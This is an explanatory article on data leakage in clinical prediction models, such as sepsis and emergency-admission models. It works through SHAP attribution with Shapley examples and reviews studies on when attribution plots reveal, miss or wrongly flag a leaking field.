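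Even a prediction made before the formal onset of sepsis may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria. The second version's median warning time was longer than 7.0 hours in only two of the four health systems. Eight cases are too few to establish a general figure, and sepsis is easier to spot in a survey about sepsis than on a busy ward, but the result is a good reason to measure warning time from clinicians' first actions.

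### Declines with other causes

A model can perform poorly in live use for reasons other than leaking inputs. The gap that Wong, Otles and colleagues found in 2021 arose at least partly because Epic had defined sepsis differently. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes alone and was imprecise. Dutta and colleagues found that the same model, tested on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis they used.

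How researchers count predictions can matter even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026) tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, again with the scores hidden from clinicians. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay, taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for the others. A live system cannot choose scores this way because the time of onset is not yet known.

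They then checked every hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, which was 0.24 lower than before, even though no input had changed. That drop is larger than any of the measured effects of leaking columns on AUROC. At the chosen threshold, the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from six to 24.

Other hospitals report smaller gaps. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight-hour horizon. They trained the model on their own patients, while Tuttle's team used the general version. The averaging may also explain some of the difference, because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the model's score didn't benefit from sepsis usually appearing early.

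Hospitals also differ in their patients and routines. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100. Lasko and colleagues distinguish such differences from errors researchers can control, such as leaks, overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data) and changed definitions. They suspect that differences between hospitals cause many of the failures, but know of no experiment that compares the two groups of causes.

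The intensive care study by Uddin and colleagues allows a rough comparison, for a single model, between the effect of a leaking field and the drop in performance at other hospitals. Removing the length of stay lowered the AUROC by about 0.02. They also trained a version of the old design on only vital signs and laboratory results, without the length of stay. Its AUROC was 0.846 on later patients from the same hospital and 0.699 on patients from 205 other hospitals, a gap of about 0.15. The old design's inputs did not identify which measurement each number came from. When the researchers added that information and rescaled each measurement separately, the gap shrank to about 0.09.

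## How SHAP attribution makes a leaking field visible

A loss of accuracy in live use does not show which input, if any, is responsible. An attribution method narrows the search by dividing each prediction among the model's inputs. If one administrative field accounts for most of an admission model's confidence, the developer can start by checking when that field was stored.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used attribution method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction.

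### The Shapley formula

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, define the share of feature *i* as

*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S* ⊆ *N*∖{*i*}</sub> [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f<sub>x</sub>*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f<sub>x</sub>*(*S*) ]

*N* is the set of all *M* features, and *S* is any subset that excludes feature *i*. *f<sub>x</sub>*(*S*) is the expected prediction for patient *x* given only the features in *S*. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected prediction when feature *i* is also known.

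The fraction with factorials is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i* if we reveal the patient's features one at a time in random order. The SHAP value is therefore the average effect of learning feature *i* over all possible orders. The order matters because features carry overlapping information. For example, a patient's age is informative on its own but adds little once we know that the hospital has found the patient a bed.

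Lundberg and colleagues explain that this is the only formula of its type with three properties. First, the shares add up exactly to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average. Second, a missing feature gets no share. Third, the formula is consistent, so if a model changes to give a feature a larger effect, that feature's share never falls. The first property is especially useful for finding leaks, because every overconfident prediction must be attributed to one or more inputs.

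### One patient, with and without a duplicate field

Take the finished record of the 78-year-old woman and a model with two inputs, her age and a field called "bed allocated". The average predicted risk of admission is 0.30. Her risk is 0.50 if the model knows only her age, 0.96 if it knows only that she has a bed, and 0.98 if it knows both. There are two possible orders, so each counts for half:

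Age = ½ (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ (0.98 − 0.96) = 0.11

Bed field = ½ (0.96 − 0.30) + ½ (0.98 − 0.50) = 0.57

The two values add up to 0.68, the difference between 0.98 and 0.30. The bed field accounts for 84% of that difference, but it would still be blank at the end of triage.

Hospital records often contain the same fact twice, as with the "departure status" and "destination on departure" fields in Western Australia. Suppose the extract also has an exact copy of the bed field. The three fields can now be added in six orders. Age adds 0.20 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.02 in the other four. Each copy of the bed field adds 0.66 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.48 in the one order where it follows age alone, and nothing in the three orders where it follows the other copy.

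Age = (2 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.02) / 6 = 0.08

Each copy = (2 × 0.66 + 1 × 0.48) / 6 = 0.30

The total is still 0.68. The copies together get 0.60, slightly more than the single field did, but each copy's bar in a chart is about half as long. It is therefore safer to add up the SHAP values of fields that describe the same event before comparing them with other inputs.

### How SHAP handles tree models

The formula needs an expected prediction for every possible group of features. The Mayo Clinic models built by Brown and colleagues have 23 inputs, which makes 2<sup>23</sup>, or about 8.4 million, groups per patient. Lundberg and colleagues found a much faster method, Tree SHAP, for models made of decision trees, such as XGBoost.

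To estimate a prediction from only some of the features, the program passes the patient's record down each tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the patient's own value. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training visits that went that way. The table shows a small tree, trained on 1,000 visits, that splits first on the bed field and then on age. This tree produces the numbers in the example above.

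| Bed allocated? | Aged 75 or over? | Visits | Predicted risk | SHAP value of bed field | SHAP value of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 125 | 0.98 | +0.57 | +0.11 |
| Yes | No | 125 | 0.94 | +0.68 | −0.04 |
| No | Yes | 150 | 0.34 | −0.19 | +0.23 |
| No | No | 600 | 0.015 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

If the program is given only the woman's age, it follows both branches of the first split. A quarter of the visits had a bed, so the estimate is 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.34 = 0.50. Tree SHAP avoids repeating this calculation for each group of features. In one pass through the tree, it tracks the share of groups of each size that reach each leaf. It then adds up the results for all the trees. Lundberg and colleagues needed 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs.

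The estimate of 0.50 for older patients' average risk is an approximation. Of the 275 older patients in the table, 125 had a bed, so their true average risk is 0.63. The estimate is too low because the program gave every patient a 25% chance of a bed, regardless of age. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a second version of Tree SHAP, which fills in the unknown features from a reference set of patients, and warns that the two versions give different results when features are correlated. In this example, their results match to two decimal places. With the true averages, the bed field would get an attribution of 0.50 and age 0.18, so the bed field ranks first in every version.

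When a field is duplicated, the attribution each column gets depends on which one the trees split on. Both versions of Tree SHAP assign zero attribution to a column that no tree uses, so if every tree split on the original bed field, the copy would look harmless. If half the trees used the original and half used the copy, each column would get about 0.29 and age would still get 0.11.

For XGBoost and similar models, SHAP values are usually in log odds instead of probabilities, so they can be larger than 1. A value of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Dave and colleagues show a hypothetical patient in Montreal whose prediction rises from the average of −0.958 to 1.152, which is a rise in probability from 28% to 76%.

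### Signs of a leak in the plots

The usual global chart is the summary plot, or beeswarm plot. Each row is a feature, with one dot per patient. The dot's horizontal position gives the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. The features with the largest SHAP values overall, ignoring sign, are at the top. For a single patient, a waterfall plot starts at the average prediction and adds each feature's SHAP value in turn until it reaches the patient's prediction.

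The most obvious sign of a leak is one field that dominates the plot. In the table above, the average size of the SHAP values is 0.32 for the bed field and 0.09 for age. But a legitimate measure of severity can dominate too. In *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness*, respiratory support is by far the strongest input, and more support raises the predicted risk of death. This makes clinical sense, but it is unclear whether all of that support had begun by the time of the prediction.

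The same study tried to rule out leakage by shuffling the outcomes among patients and repeating the evaluation. The AUROC of one of its simpler models fell to 0.548, close to chance. This test can reveal faults in the evaluation procedure, but it can't detect a leaking column, because shuffling the outcomes also breaks the column's link to them.

A leaking field's dominance is also easy to miss when the leak affects few patients. Suppose a late code adds 0.60 to the predicted risk of 2% of patients and nothing to the rest. Its average SHAP value is only 0.012, so a bar chart of averages would place it far below age. A beeswarm plot would show a thin tail of dots far to the right. Waterfall plots of the most confident predictions can also reveal a rare leak, since it will often be responsible for some of them.

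A second sign is a wide gap between two clusters of a field's SHAP values. In the table, the bed field's values are between 0.57 and 0.68 for patients with a bed and between −0.23 and −0.19 for the others. Any yes-or-no input, such as arrival by ambulance, produces two clusters, so the gap is a sign of leakage only if the other inputs can't offset it. Age can't offset it here, since every patient with a bed has a predicted risk of at least 0.94 and nobody without one exceeds 0.34.

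The direction of an effect can also be suspicious. In the Montreal model, patients with many emergency visits in the past year seemed less likely to need admission, which surprised Dave and colleagues. They found that actual admission rates rose as the number of earlier visits increased from zero to five, a range that covers nearly all patients. In the middle triage category, for example, the rate went from 14% to 28%. It fell only among people with 12 or more visits, partly because there were so few of them. The count uses only past visits, so it obeys the availability rule and is a valid feature despite the odd direction.

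Finally, a field may matter only through its default value. Suppose "minutes until seen by a doctor" is blank for patients who left before being seen, and a developer replaces the blanks with zero. A dependence plot, which shows each patient's SHAP value against the feature's value, might be nearly flat from 1 to 300 minutes and drop sharply at 0. The model would then be using the field only to identify the patients who left. A beeswarm plot would show this less clearly because these patients would look like people whom a doctor saw at once.

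*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows how to follow such problems over time, using four years of data from two large hospitals and a model that predicts how long procedures will take. The researchers divided the model's error, rather than its prediction, among the features and plotted each feature's share by date. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms from about two-thirds of the way through the records, and the plot for one of those rooms clearly showed when the error started. Another plot had a spike that the researchers had not introduced, which came from a period when one hospital left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures.

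A hospital could use the same plots when it moves a model from finished records to live data. If a field is suddenly blank for everyone, its share of the error should jump. However, the hospital can't calculate the error until it knows the outcomes.

### Gain, permutation importance and SHAP

Besides SHAP, analysts can rank inputs by gain, the measure of improved fit introduced earlier, or by permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling one column of the test data.

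| Method | Shows direction? | Explains one patient? | Two copies of a leaking field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | No | No | Credit goes to whichever copy the trees split on |
| Permutation importance | No | No | Each copy can look less important, because the model still has the other |
| SHAP | Yes | Yes | The copies share the credit if the model uses both |

Lundberg and colleagues show that gain can be inconsistent. In their example, fever and cough are independent and each affects half of the patients. Model A predicts a risk score of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 to this score for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more than in Model A. The tree for Model B therefore splits on cough first. Measured as the reduction in variance, the gain of cough falls from 800 in Model A to 625 in Model B, while that of fever rises from 400 to 800. For a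 patient with both symptoms, the SHAP value of cough rises from 30 to 35 and that of fever stays at 30. Permutation importance also ranks cough above fever in Model B.

This flaw matters for leaks because a tree often splits on a leaking field first. A strong leak will still stand out, as the bed field does with about 92% of the gain in the tree that includes it. Gain is a reasonable first check because tree software calculates it with little extra work, but it may understate weaker leaks.

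Its other weakness is that it doesn't show direction, so the role of the corneal injury code in the study by Ramadan and colleagues was unclear. A SHAP plot of the same model would show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk.

One advantage of permutation importance over ordinary SHAP values is that it uses the test outcomes, so it measures how much the test score depends on a field. SHAP values measure how much the predictions depend on the field, whether those predictions are right or wrong. The two measures can differ if a model relies heavily on a field that doesn't improve its test score.

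Lundberg and colleagues also tested how well each method identifies the inputs that drive individual predictions. They trained a model to rate the sentiment of tweets about airlines. Then, in each of 2,928 other tweets, they replaced the word feature that each method ranked as most negative. Replacing the features ranked by SHAP changed the predictions most. The comparison favours SHAP somewhat, because gain and permutation importance could only be used to pick one feature for the whole dataset. That limitation also matters for leak detection, since some leaks affect only a small group of patients.

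### The "Unspecified" diagnosis in New York

Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) found a leak of this kind in an admission model at NYU Langone Medical Center, as described in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*. Instead of SHAP, they used a program that removed each patient's recorded items one at a time, always choosing the one that changed the score most, until the predicted outcome flipped. The removed items were the explanation for that patient. The program then grouped patients with the same explanation and showed each group's size, the share admitted and the model's errors.

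The first version of the model used only the medicines that patients received in the emergency department. A neural network reached a test AUROC of 0.80 with data on 5,980 patients. But some medicines were ambiguous. For example, a contrast agent taken before a scan shows that the doctor suspects something, but not what the scan will find. The team therefore collected data on 154,580 patients and added their final diagnoses. The AUROC was 0.88 with the diagnoses and 0.68 without them.

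When the model included diagnoses, they made up nearly all the explanations, and the medicines became almost irrelevant. Some diagnoses predicted admission almost perfectly by themselves. The hospital had admitted 290 of 293 patients in the group for small bowel obstruction and 114 of 115 in the group for sepsis. Krause and colleagues concluded that the "labels are leaking", because doctors decide on admission at the time of the final diagnosis. They thought the model was doing little more than looking up the admission rate for each diagnosis.

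The largest group had the diagnosis "Unspecified". It contained 2,619 patients, of whom the hospital had admitted 2,105, or about 80%, compared with 20% of all patients. This high admission rate makes no clinical sense, since a missing diagnosis doesn't indicate how ill a patient is. Krause and colleagues traced it to a documentation policy that, until it changed, had allowed doctors to omit the diagnosis if they admitted the patient. They could not explain why the other patients in the group went home.

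The blank therefore recorded the doctor's decision, and only under the old policy. After the change, a model that relied on it would probably overestimate the risk for patients without a diagnosis. The test could not show this because the team had split the patients at random, so both the training and test sets could include visits from before and after the change.

The "Unspecified" group was only about 2% of the test patients, so a bar chart of average importance might have hidden it. Grouping patients by explanation brought it to the top of the list. SHAP users can do something similar by clustering patients by their SHAP values, as Lundberg and colleagues describe. Patients whose predictions depend on the same blank field should then fall in the same cluster.

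The groups also exposed a likely data error. In the model without diagnoses, 62,776 test patients, about half, had no medicine on record, yet the hospital had admitted 18% of them, almost the same as the overall rate. Patients who really needed no medicine would likely have been admitted far less often, so Krause and colleagues suspected a fault in data capture. The first dataset had not included such patients. When the team removed them from the second, the AUROC without diagnoses returned to 0.80.

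This makes it hard to say how much the diagnoses inflated the result. If much of the medicine data was missing, the rise from 0.68 to 0.88 overstates their effect, because the diagnoses partly replaced information that would be available to a live model. Krause and colleagues did not report a model that included diagnoses but excluded the patients without medicines. They judged the medicines-only model to be more useful in practice, despite its lower score.

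### Bed information in a Korean model

Seo, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of hospitalization and waiting time within 24 hours*, studied a hospital in Seoul. All 49,266 patients in the final data already needed a hospital bed, and the model predicts which of them will wait 24 hours or more, as 9.2% did. Despite the title, it does not predict who needs admission. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.860 with structured data alone and 0.922 with words from free-text notes added.

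The input "Bed information - Confirm" stands out in the SHAP plot and pushes the prediction towards a long wait. Its name suggests that it measures the word "confirm" in staff notes about beds, since the researchers turned those notes into word features. A note might say, for example, that someone still has to confirm a bed. If the input meant that staff had secured a bed, one would expect it to push the prediction towards a shorter wait.

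Whether this is a leak depends on when staff wrote the note. The model is meant to run once a doctor has completed the form requesting hospital care, so a note written before then is a legitimate and useful input. But Seo and colleagues say that staff can update these notes as soon as circumstances change. If the extract contains only the latest version, a patient who has waited 20 hours may have a note that reflects the delay. Seo and colleagues do not report when staff enter the bed information, so there is no basis yet for calling it a leak. The hospital could find out by comparing the time of each note with that of the form.

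"Admission reservation time" deserves more suspicion. Among the 255 patients with the highest predicted risk of a long wait, it has an average SHAP value of 3.95, and the next input has 1.06. If these values are in log odds, as seems likely from their size, the reservation time changes those patients' predicted odds by a factor of about 50. Seo and colleagues calculated the target by subtracting the arrival time from the reservation time, so a model given both complete times could reconstruct the target.

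The results suggest that the model did not work out the wait exactly, since a related model that predicts the wait in hours was off by about three hours on average. Perhaps the input contains only the time of day, in which case waits of three and 27 hours could look the same. Decision trees are also poor at subtracting one input from another, so an error of three hours doesn't rule out a leak.

The researchers removed fields tagged "Admission" because they described future events, but "Date of admission" appears among the top eight inputs for patients at low risk of a long wait. This could be the planned date that doctors write on the request form, in which case it would be available in time. The definition of the target is also unclear. In one passage, the wait ends when the hospital receives the request form, which would be before the model runs. Elsewhere, the target is the patient's total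 time in the department.

### Words in clinical notes

SHAP can also divide a prediction among the words of a note. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) did this for a language model that predicts whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. Of 1,956 patients at a Californian hospital, 438 went home the next day. The researchers had filtered the notes by timestamp, but "discharge", its abbreviation "dc" and phrases about leaving soon still had some of the highest SHAP values. The notes contained sentences such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow".

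Cho and colleagues masked these words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its probabilities became better calibrated and more conservative, but its AUROC and AUPRC did not consistently improve, and it identified fewer of the patients who went home the next day. They accept that some of the words may reflect legitimate plans. If a surgeon wrote "home tomorrow" before the prediction time, the phrase satisfies the availability rule.

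The timestamp filter may be a bigger problem. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards. If this left in notes from the days after surgery, the choice of notes depended on the outcome, and the model could identify long-stay patients from any sign that surgery had happened days earlier. The article also describes the inputs as notes from the day of surgery only, which would avoid this problem.

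The same study trained models on structured data, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95. Procedure codes and demographic details dominated their SHAP plots, which Cho and colleagues took as a sign of clinically plausible behaviour. They may well be right, because the type of operation strongly affects how long people stay. But these are CPT codes, which US hospitals use for billing. If coders finalised them after discharge, the codes could also include procedures that followed a complication. The SHAP plots don't show when the codes were stored, so that needs to be checked separately.

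Text fields can also reveal the diagnosis. In *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, a field called "RS" in Indian hospital records had unusually high SHAP values. The researchers removed it because it contained phrases such as "wheeze present", which they considered explicit diagnostic terms. The removal was cautious, since doctors hear wheezing during the examination and the field would be valid in a model that runs afterward. The researchers also warn that SHAP can't rule out other leaks.

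### What the plots look like with triage data alone

Recent models that use only information from arrival or triage are a useful comparison. The table includes the Boston model of Şakiroğlu and Çolak because it first predicts on arrival, but its ranking comes from the prediction two hours later. It does not need SHAP because its structure directly shows each input's effect on the log odds.

| Model | AUROC | Highest-ranked inputs |
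|---|---|---|
| Dave and colleagues, Montreal (XGBoost) | 0.861 | Age, followed by inputs such as triage category, arrival mode, pulse, temperature and past hospital stays |
| Brown and colleagues, Mayo Clinic (CatBoost) | 0.870 | Triage category, then vital signs, complaint and arrival mode |
| Şakiroğlu and Çolak, Boston (glass-box model) | 0.805 on arrival | After two hours: arrival mode, triage category, number of home medicines, number of medicines given |

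In all three, the attribution is spread across several inputs, most of which describe how ill the patient is or was before the visit. The order of the inputs varies. Age ranks first in Montreal, but Brown and colleagues found that it mattered less than vital signs. These differences don't indicate leakage, because hospitals have different patients and the researchers prepared their inputs differently.

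The effects are also moderate. The strongest input in Boston, whether the patient walked in, had an average effect of 0.92 in log odds, which changes the odds by a factor of 2.5. Arrival by ambulance was a separate input with an average effect of 0.59. Şakiroğlu and Çolak note that having both inputs divides one fact between two correlated columns, as with the duplicated bed field, although here the fact is known on arrival.

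The number of home medicines ranked fourth. The AUROC on arrival fell only from 0.805 to 0.801 in the stricter analysis by Şakiroğlu and Çolak, which left out late entries. Late entries therefore contributed little to the result, and the ranking alone could not have shown this.

Brown and colleagues argue that their complaint category, arrival mode and reason for visit are not direct leaks, because triage staff record them before anyone decides on admission. They acknowledge that these fields may reflect the nurse's judgement of how ill the patient is. The argument is still sound, since a live model would have the same judgement available. It also explains why triage category can rank first without revealing the outcome. The middle category included about 60% of the admitted patients and 65% of those who went home.

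The respiratory rates in the Mayo results would still be worth checking. Brown and colleagues describe a 97-year-old patient whose "elevated respiratory rate (16)" pushed the prediction towards admission. But 16 breaths a minute is normal for an adult and below the median of 18 among patients who went home. Admitted patients had a median of 17 in the training data and 16 in the test data, although one would expect sicker patients to breathe faster. Nurses may estimate the rate for many patients, or some of the values may have been recorded after treatment, which would make them unavailable at triage. Brown and colleagues describe all of them as triage measurements, and the timestamps would show whether that is right.

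## When attribution misses a leak or accuses a valid feature

SHAP uses only the model and the values in the table, so a field's SHAP value is the same whether staff entered it at triage or a week after discharge. An attribution plot therefore could not have shown the coding delay in the Australian bed forecasts.

*Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for assessing explanations of medical imaging models, distinguishes fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does, from plausibility, which is how well it matches what experts know about the subject. Suppose a classifier uses patient information in the background of the image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights this information has high fidelity and low plausibility, so a reviewer would notice the fault. Many leaking fields in hospital records are harder to notice because they are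 clinically plausible.

### How a leak escapes the plot

SHAP splits credit between correlated fields, as with the duplicated bed field, but the split can be arbitrary. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this happens in models such as XGBoost, which build trees in sequence so that each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on one of two nearly identical fields, the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to split on that field too, and its advantage grows with each tree. With another random seed, the model could favour the other field and make almost the same predictions.

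On a breast cancer dataset in which several columns describe the size of the same tumour, SHAP rankings from the usual single best model scored only 0.376 for stability across repeated runs. Averaging SHAP values over a varied set of independently trained models raised the score to 0.925. In the study's simulations, one very large model gave less stable rankings than an ordinary one. A leaking field that overlaps with a valid one could therefore rank second in one run and ninth in the next, and an auditor who trains only one model might see the lower rank.

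Attribution can also miss many weak leaks. Suppose an extract contains 40 fields that staff complete on the ward, each with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.01, while age has 0.09. None of the 40 would appear near the top of the plot, but together they could move a prediction by 0.40 if their SHAP values all had the same sign. Adding up SHAP values by source, such as all fields from the inpatient billing system, would show the combined effect.

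Some fields reveal the outcome only in combination. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient's stay will run past a change of shift, using the shift of arrival and the shift of departure. There are two shifts. Half of the patients arrive in each and half leave in each, and the shift of departure is independent of the shift of arrival. Either field alone leaves the chance at 50%, but the two together determine the outcome. For a patient who stays past the change, each field's SHAP value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.25. The arrival shift is a valid input that predicts nothing by itself, yet it receives half of the attribution for the leak. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, use a similar case to show that the top-ranked features are not always the most predictive set.

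A leak that makes clinical sense is probably the most likely to survive a review. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians judged that a SHAP ranking fitted their experience well. Its main inputs included weight regain and HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar), but patients regain weight after the operation, and doctors usually define remission partly by HbA1c. The clinicians' ratings would be the same for a follow-up model, which could use values recorded before its prediction, as for a model that advises patients before surgery, which could not use values recorded after the operation.

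*Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care*, a study of automated test ordering for children in the emergency department, proposes checking validity by comparing the important features with the researchers' own clinical judgement. This check would catch an admission number, but in a model that orders ultrasound scans it would probably miss a surgeon's note about suspected appendicitis, even if the surgeon wrote the note after the scan.

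An average SHAP value can hide a leak at a single hospital, just as it can hide a late code that few patients have. Suppose a model predicts deterioration at 20 hospitals of equal size, and one of them overwrites the triage category when a patient gets worse. If the hospital is also an input to the model, the average SHAP value of the category might be 0.30 there and 0.10 elsewhere. The overall average is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.11, which looks normal for a triage category. Separate plots for each hospital would show the difference.

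### Interventional and conditional SHAP

Versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in the features they treat as unknown. Interventional SHAP takes the missing values from other patients regardless of the known features, while conditional SHAP takes them from patients whose known features resemble those of the patient being explained. The two versions agree when features are independent, but hospital fields rarely are.

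This example adapts one from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). Half of all finished visits have a bed request, and a model predicts a probability of admission of 1 if there is one and 0 if there isn't. The model ignores how the patient arrived, but 90% of patients with a bed request came by ambulance, compared with 10% of the others. For a patient who has a bed request and came by ambulance, the prediction is 1.00, while the average prediction across all visits is 0.50.

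| Version | Bed request | Arrival by ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½ (1.00 − 0.50) + ½ (1.00 − 0.50) = 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional | ½ (1.00 − 0.50) + ½ (1.00 − 0.90) = 0.30 | ½ (0.90 − 0.50) + ½ (1.00 − 1.00) = 0.20 |

Conditional SHAP takes 40% of the credit away from the leaking field and gives it to a valid field that the model never uses.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that crediting unused features can be an advantage, because it may reveal that a model relies on a proxy. The classic case is redlining, in which a lender discriminates by race without recording race, by treating neighbourhoods differently. An auditor could not find hidden leaks in an admission model by calculating the conditional credit of a disposition field that the model never received. Disposition is the outcome, so it would get credit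 in any admission model that works, whether or not the model has a leak.

Researchers disagree about which version of SHAP to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management. They object that interventional SHAP tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated features, where many of the invented combinations lie far from the training data. In an emergency department, interventional SHAP might combine "did not wait" with three hours of treatment, and the model's prediction for such a patient means little.

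*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that interventional values suit someone who wants to know why a model made a prediction, while conditional values suit a scientist looking for relationships in the data. Someone looking for leaks wants to know what the model uses, so interventional values seem the better default. Conditional values are also harder to estimate. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared a fast approximation with a slower reference calculation. The two agreed on the top feature 63% of the time for conditional SHAP and 80% of the time for standard interventional SHAP.

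The choice of patients can also hide a leak. If a hospital runs interventional SHAP on live visits and takes the replacement values from live visits too, the bed request is blank in every record. Replacing one blank with another doesn't change the prediction, so the leaking field gets an attribution of exactly zero. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows a similar problem with images. The researchers added a coloured or otherwise artificial patch to training pictures of sheep, and the model then mistook many sheep without the patch for cows. A standard attribution method could not reveal the cause from those test pictures because the patch wasn't in them. An auditor should therefore explain predictions on finished records, where the suspect fields have values.

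### Valid features that look like leaks

Suppose a clerk records at registration whether a family doctor has already arranged a specialist review, and the hospital admits 90% of patients who have one. The field's SHAP plot would look much like the bed field's, with large values in two separate clusters. But the clerk made the entry at 10:00, before the model runs at the end of triage, so the model can use it. A developer who deletes the field because of the plot makes the model less accurate without removing any leakage.

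Attribution can also highlight an input that the model does not rely on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that a model for estimating bone age learned to use the tag. They also trained a normal model that did not rely on the tag. They compared each model's explanations of tagged images with an ideal explanation that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the flawed model across four attribution methods, and still 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal model.

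SHAP was not one of the four methods. Since Tree SHAP gives no credit to a column that no tree uses, this kind of false alarm is less likely in a hospital table than in an image, but it can still occur with other methods. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tested tables, images and text by making an irrelevant feature correlate with the outcome only after training. The proposed correction reduced the resulting errors for every explanation method tested, which suggests that none was immune.

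An explanation that gives a suspect feature a little importance may also be accurate. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to speech recordings so that a model would use them to recognise emotions. The explanations located the coughs well, with an AUROC of 0.92. But explanations of a model trained on the original recordings also gave some importance to a cough. The researchers thought the cough probably did affect that model's scores slightly, because the model had seen so few coughs in training.

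### Tests with people who did not know about the flaw

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess models that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for the flawed model.

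| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (highlights important pixels) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (tests the effect of named concepts) | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions (show influential training images) | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the flawed model. The explanations helped somewhat even without a warning, since people who used SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal model a 4 and the flawed one a 3, but a 3 is too weak a response to keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

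A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argued that some explanation methods may detect unknown flaws and proposed a score for comparing them. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) tested an automated search for recurring sounds in a model's explanations. The researchers planted five spurious signals, and models learned four. The search clearly identified three of these four and described the other, wind, vaguely as a "continuous sound". It raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, although a planted sound is probably easier to recognise than a late entry in a hospital table.

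Results are less favourable in studies of people. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 non-experts explanations of biased models from SHAP, LIME and three other tools. Displays with explicit values for each feature helped people notice the bias, but only slightly. The survey asked directly whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, which is a strong hint. A field name such as "sex" also suggests bias by itself, whereas "ward" or "stream" does not suggest that the field was filled in late.

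Extra information can make people less critical of a model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested 83 people with a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% from predicting that everyone passes. Some participants also saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates, which were correct but irrelevant to how the model made its predictions. Those who saw the most extra information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. No participant fully identified which features the model used. The researchers deliberately left out feature importance, so the study did not test SHAP, but many audit reports surround a SHAP plot with the same kinds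 of charts.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested SHAP in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. None of the eight versions reliably improved their decisions, but conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. A review of clinician studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a highlighted image, but the difference was not significant.

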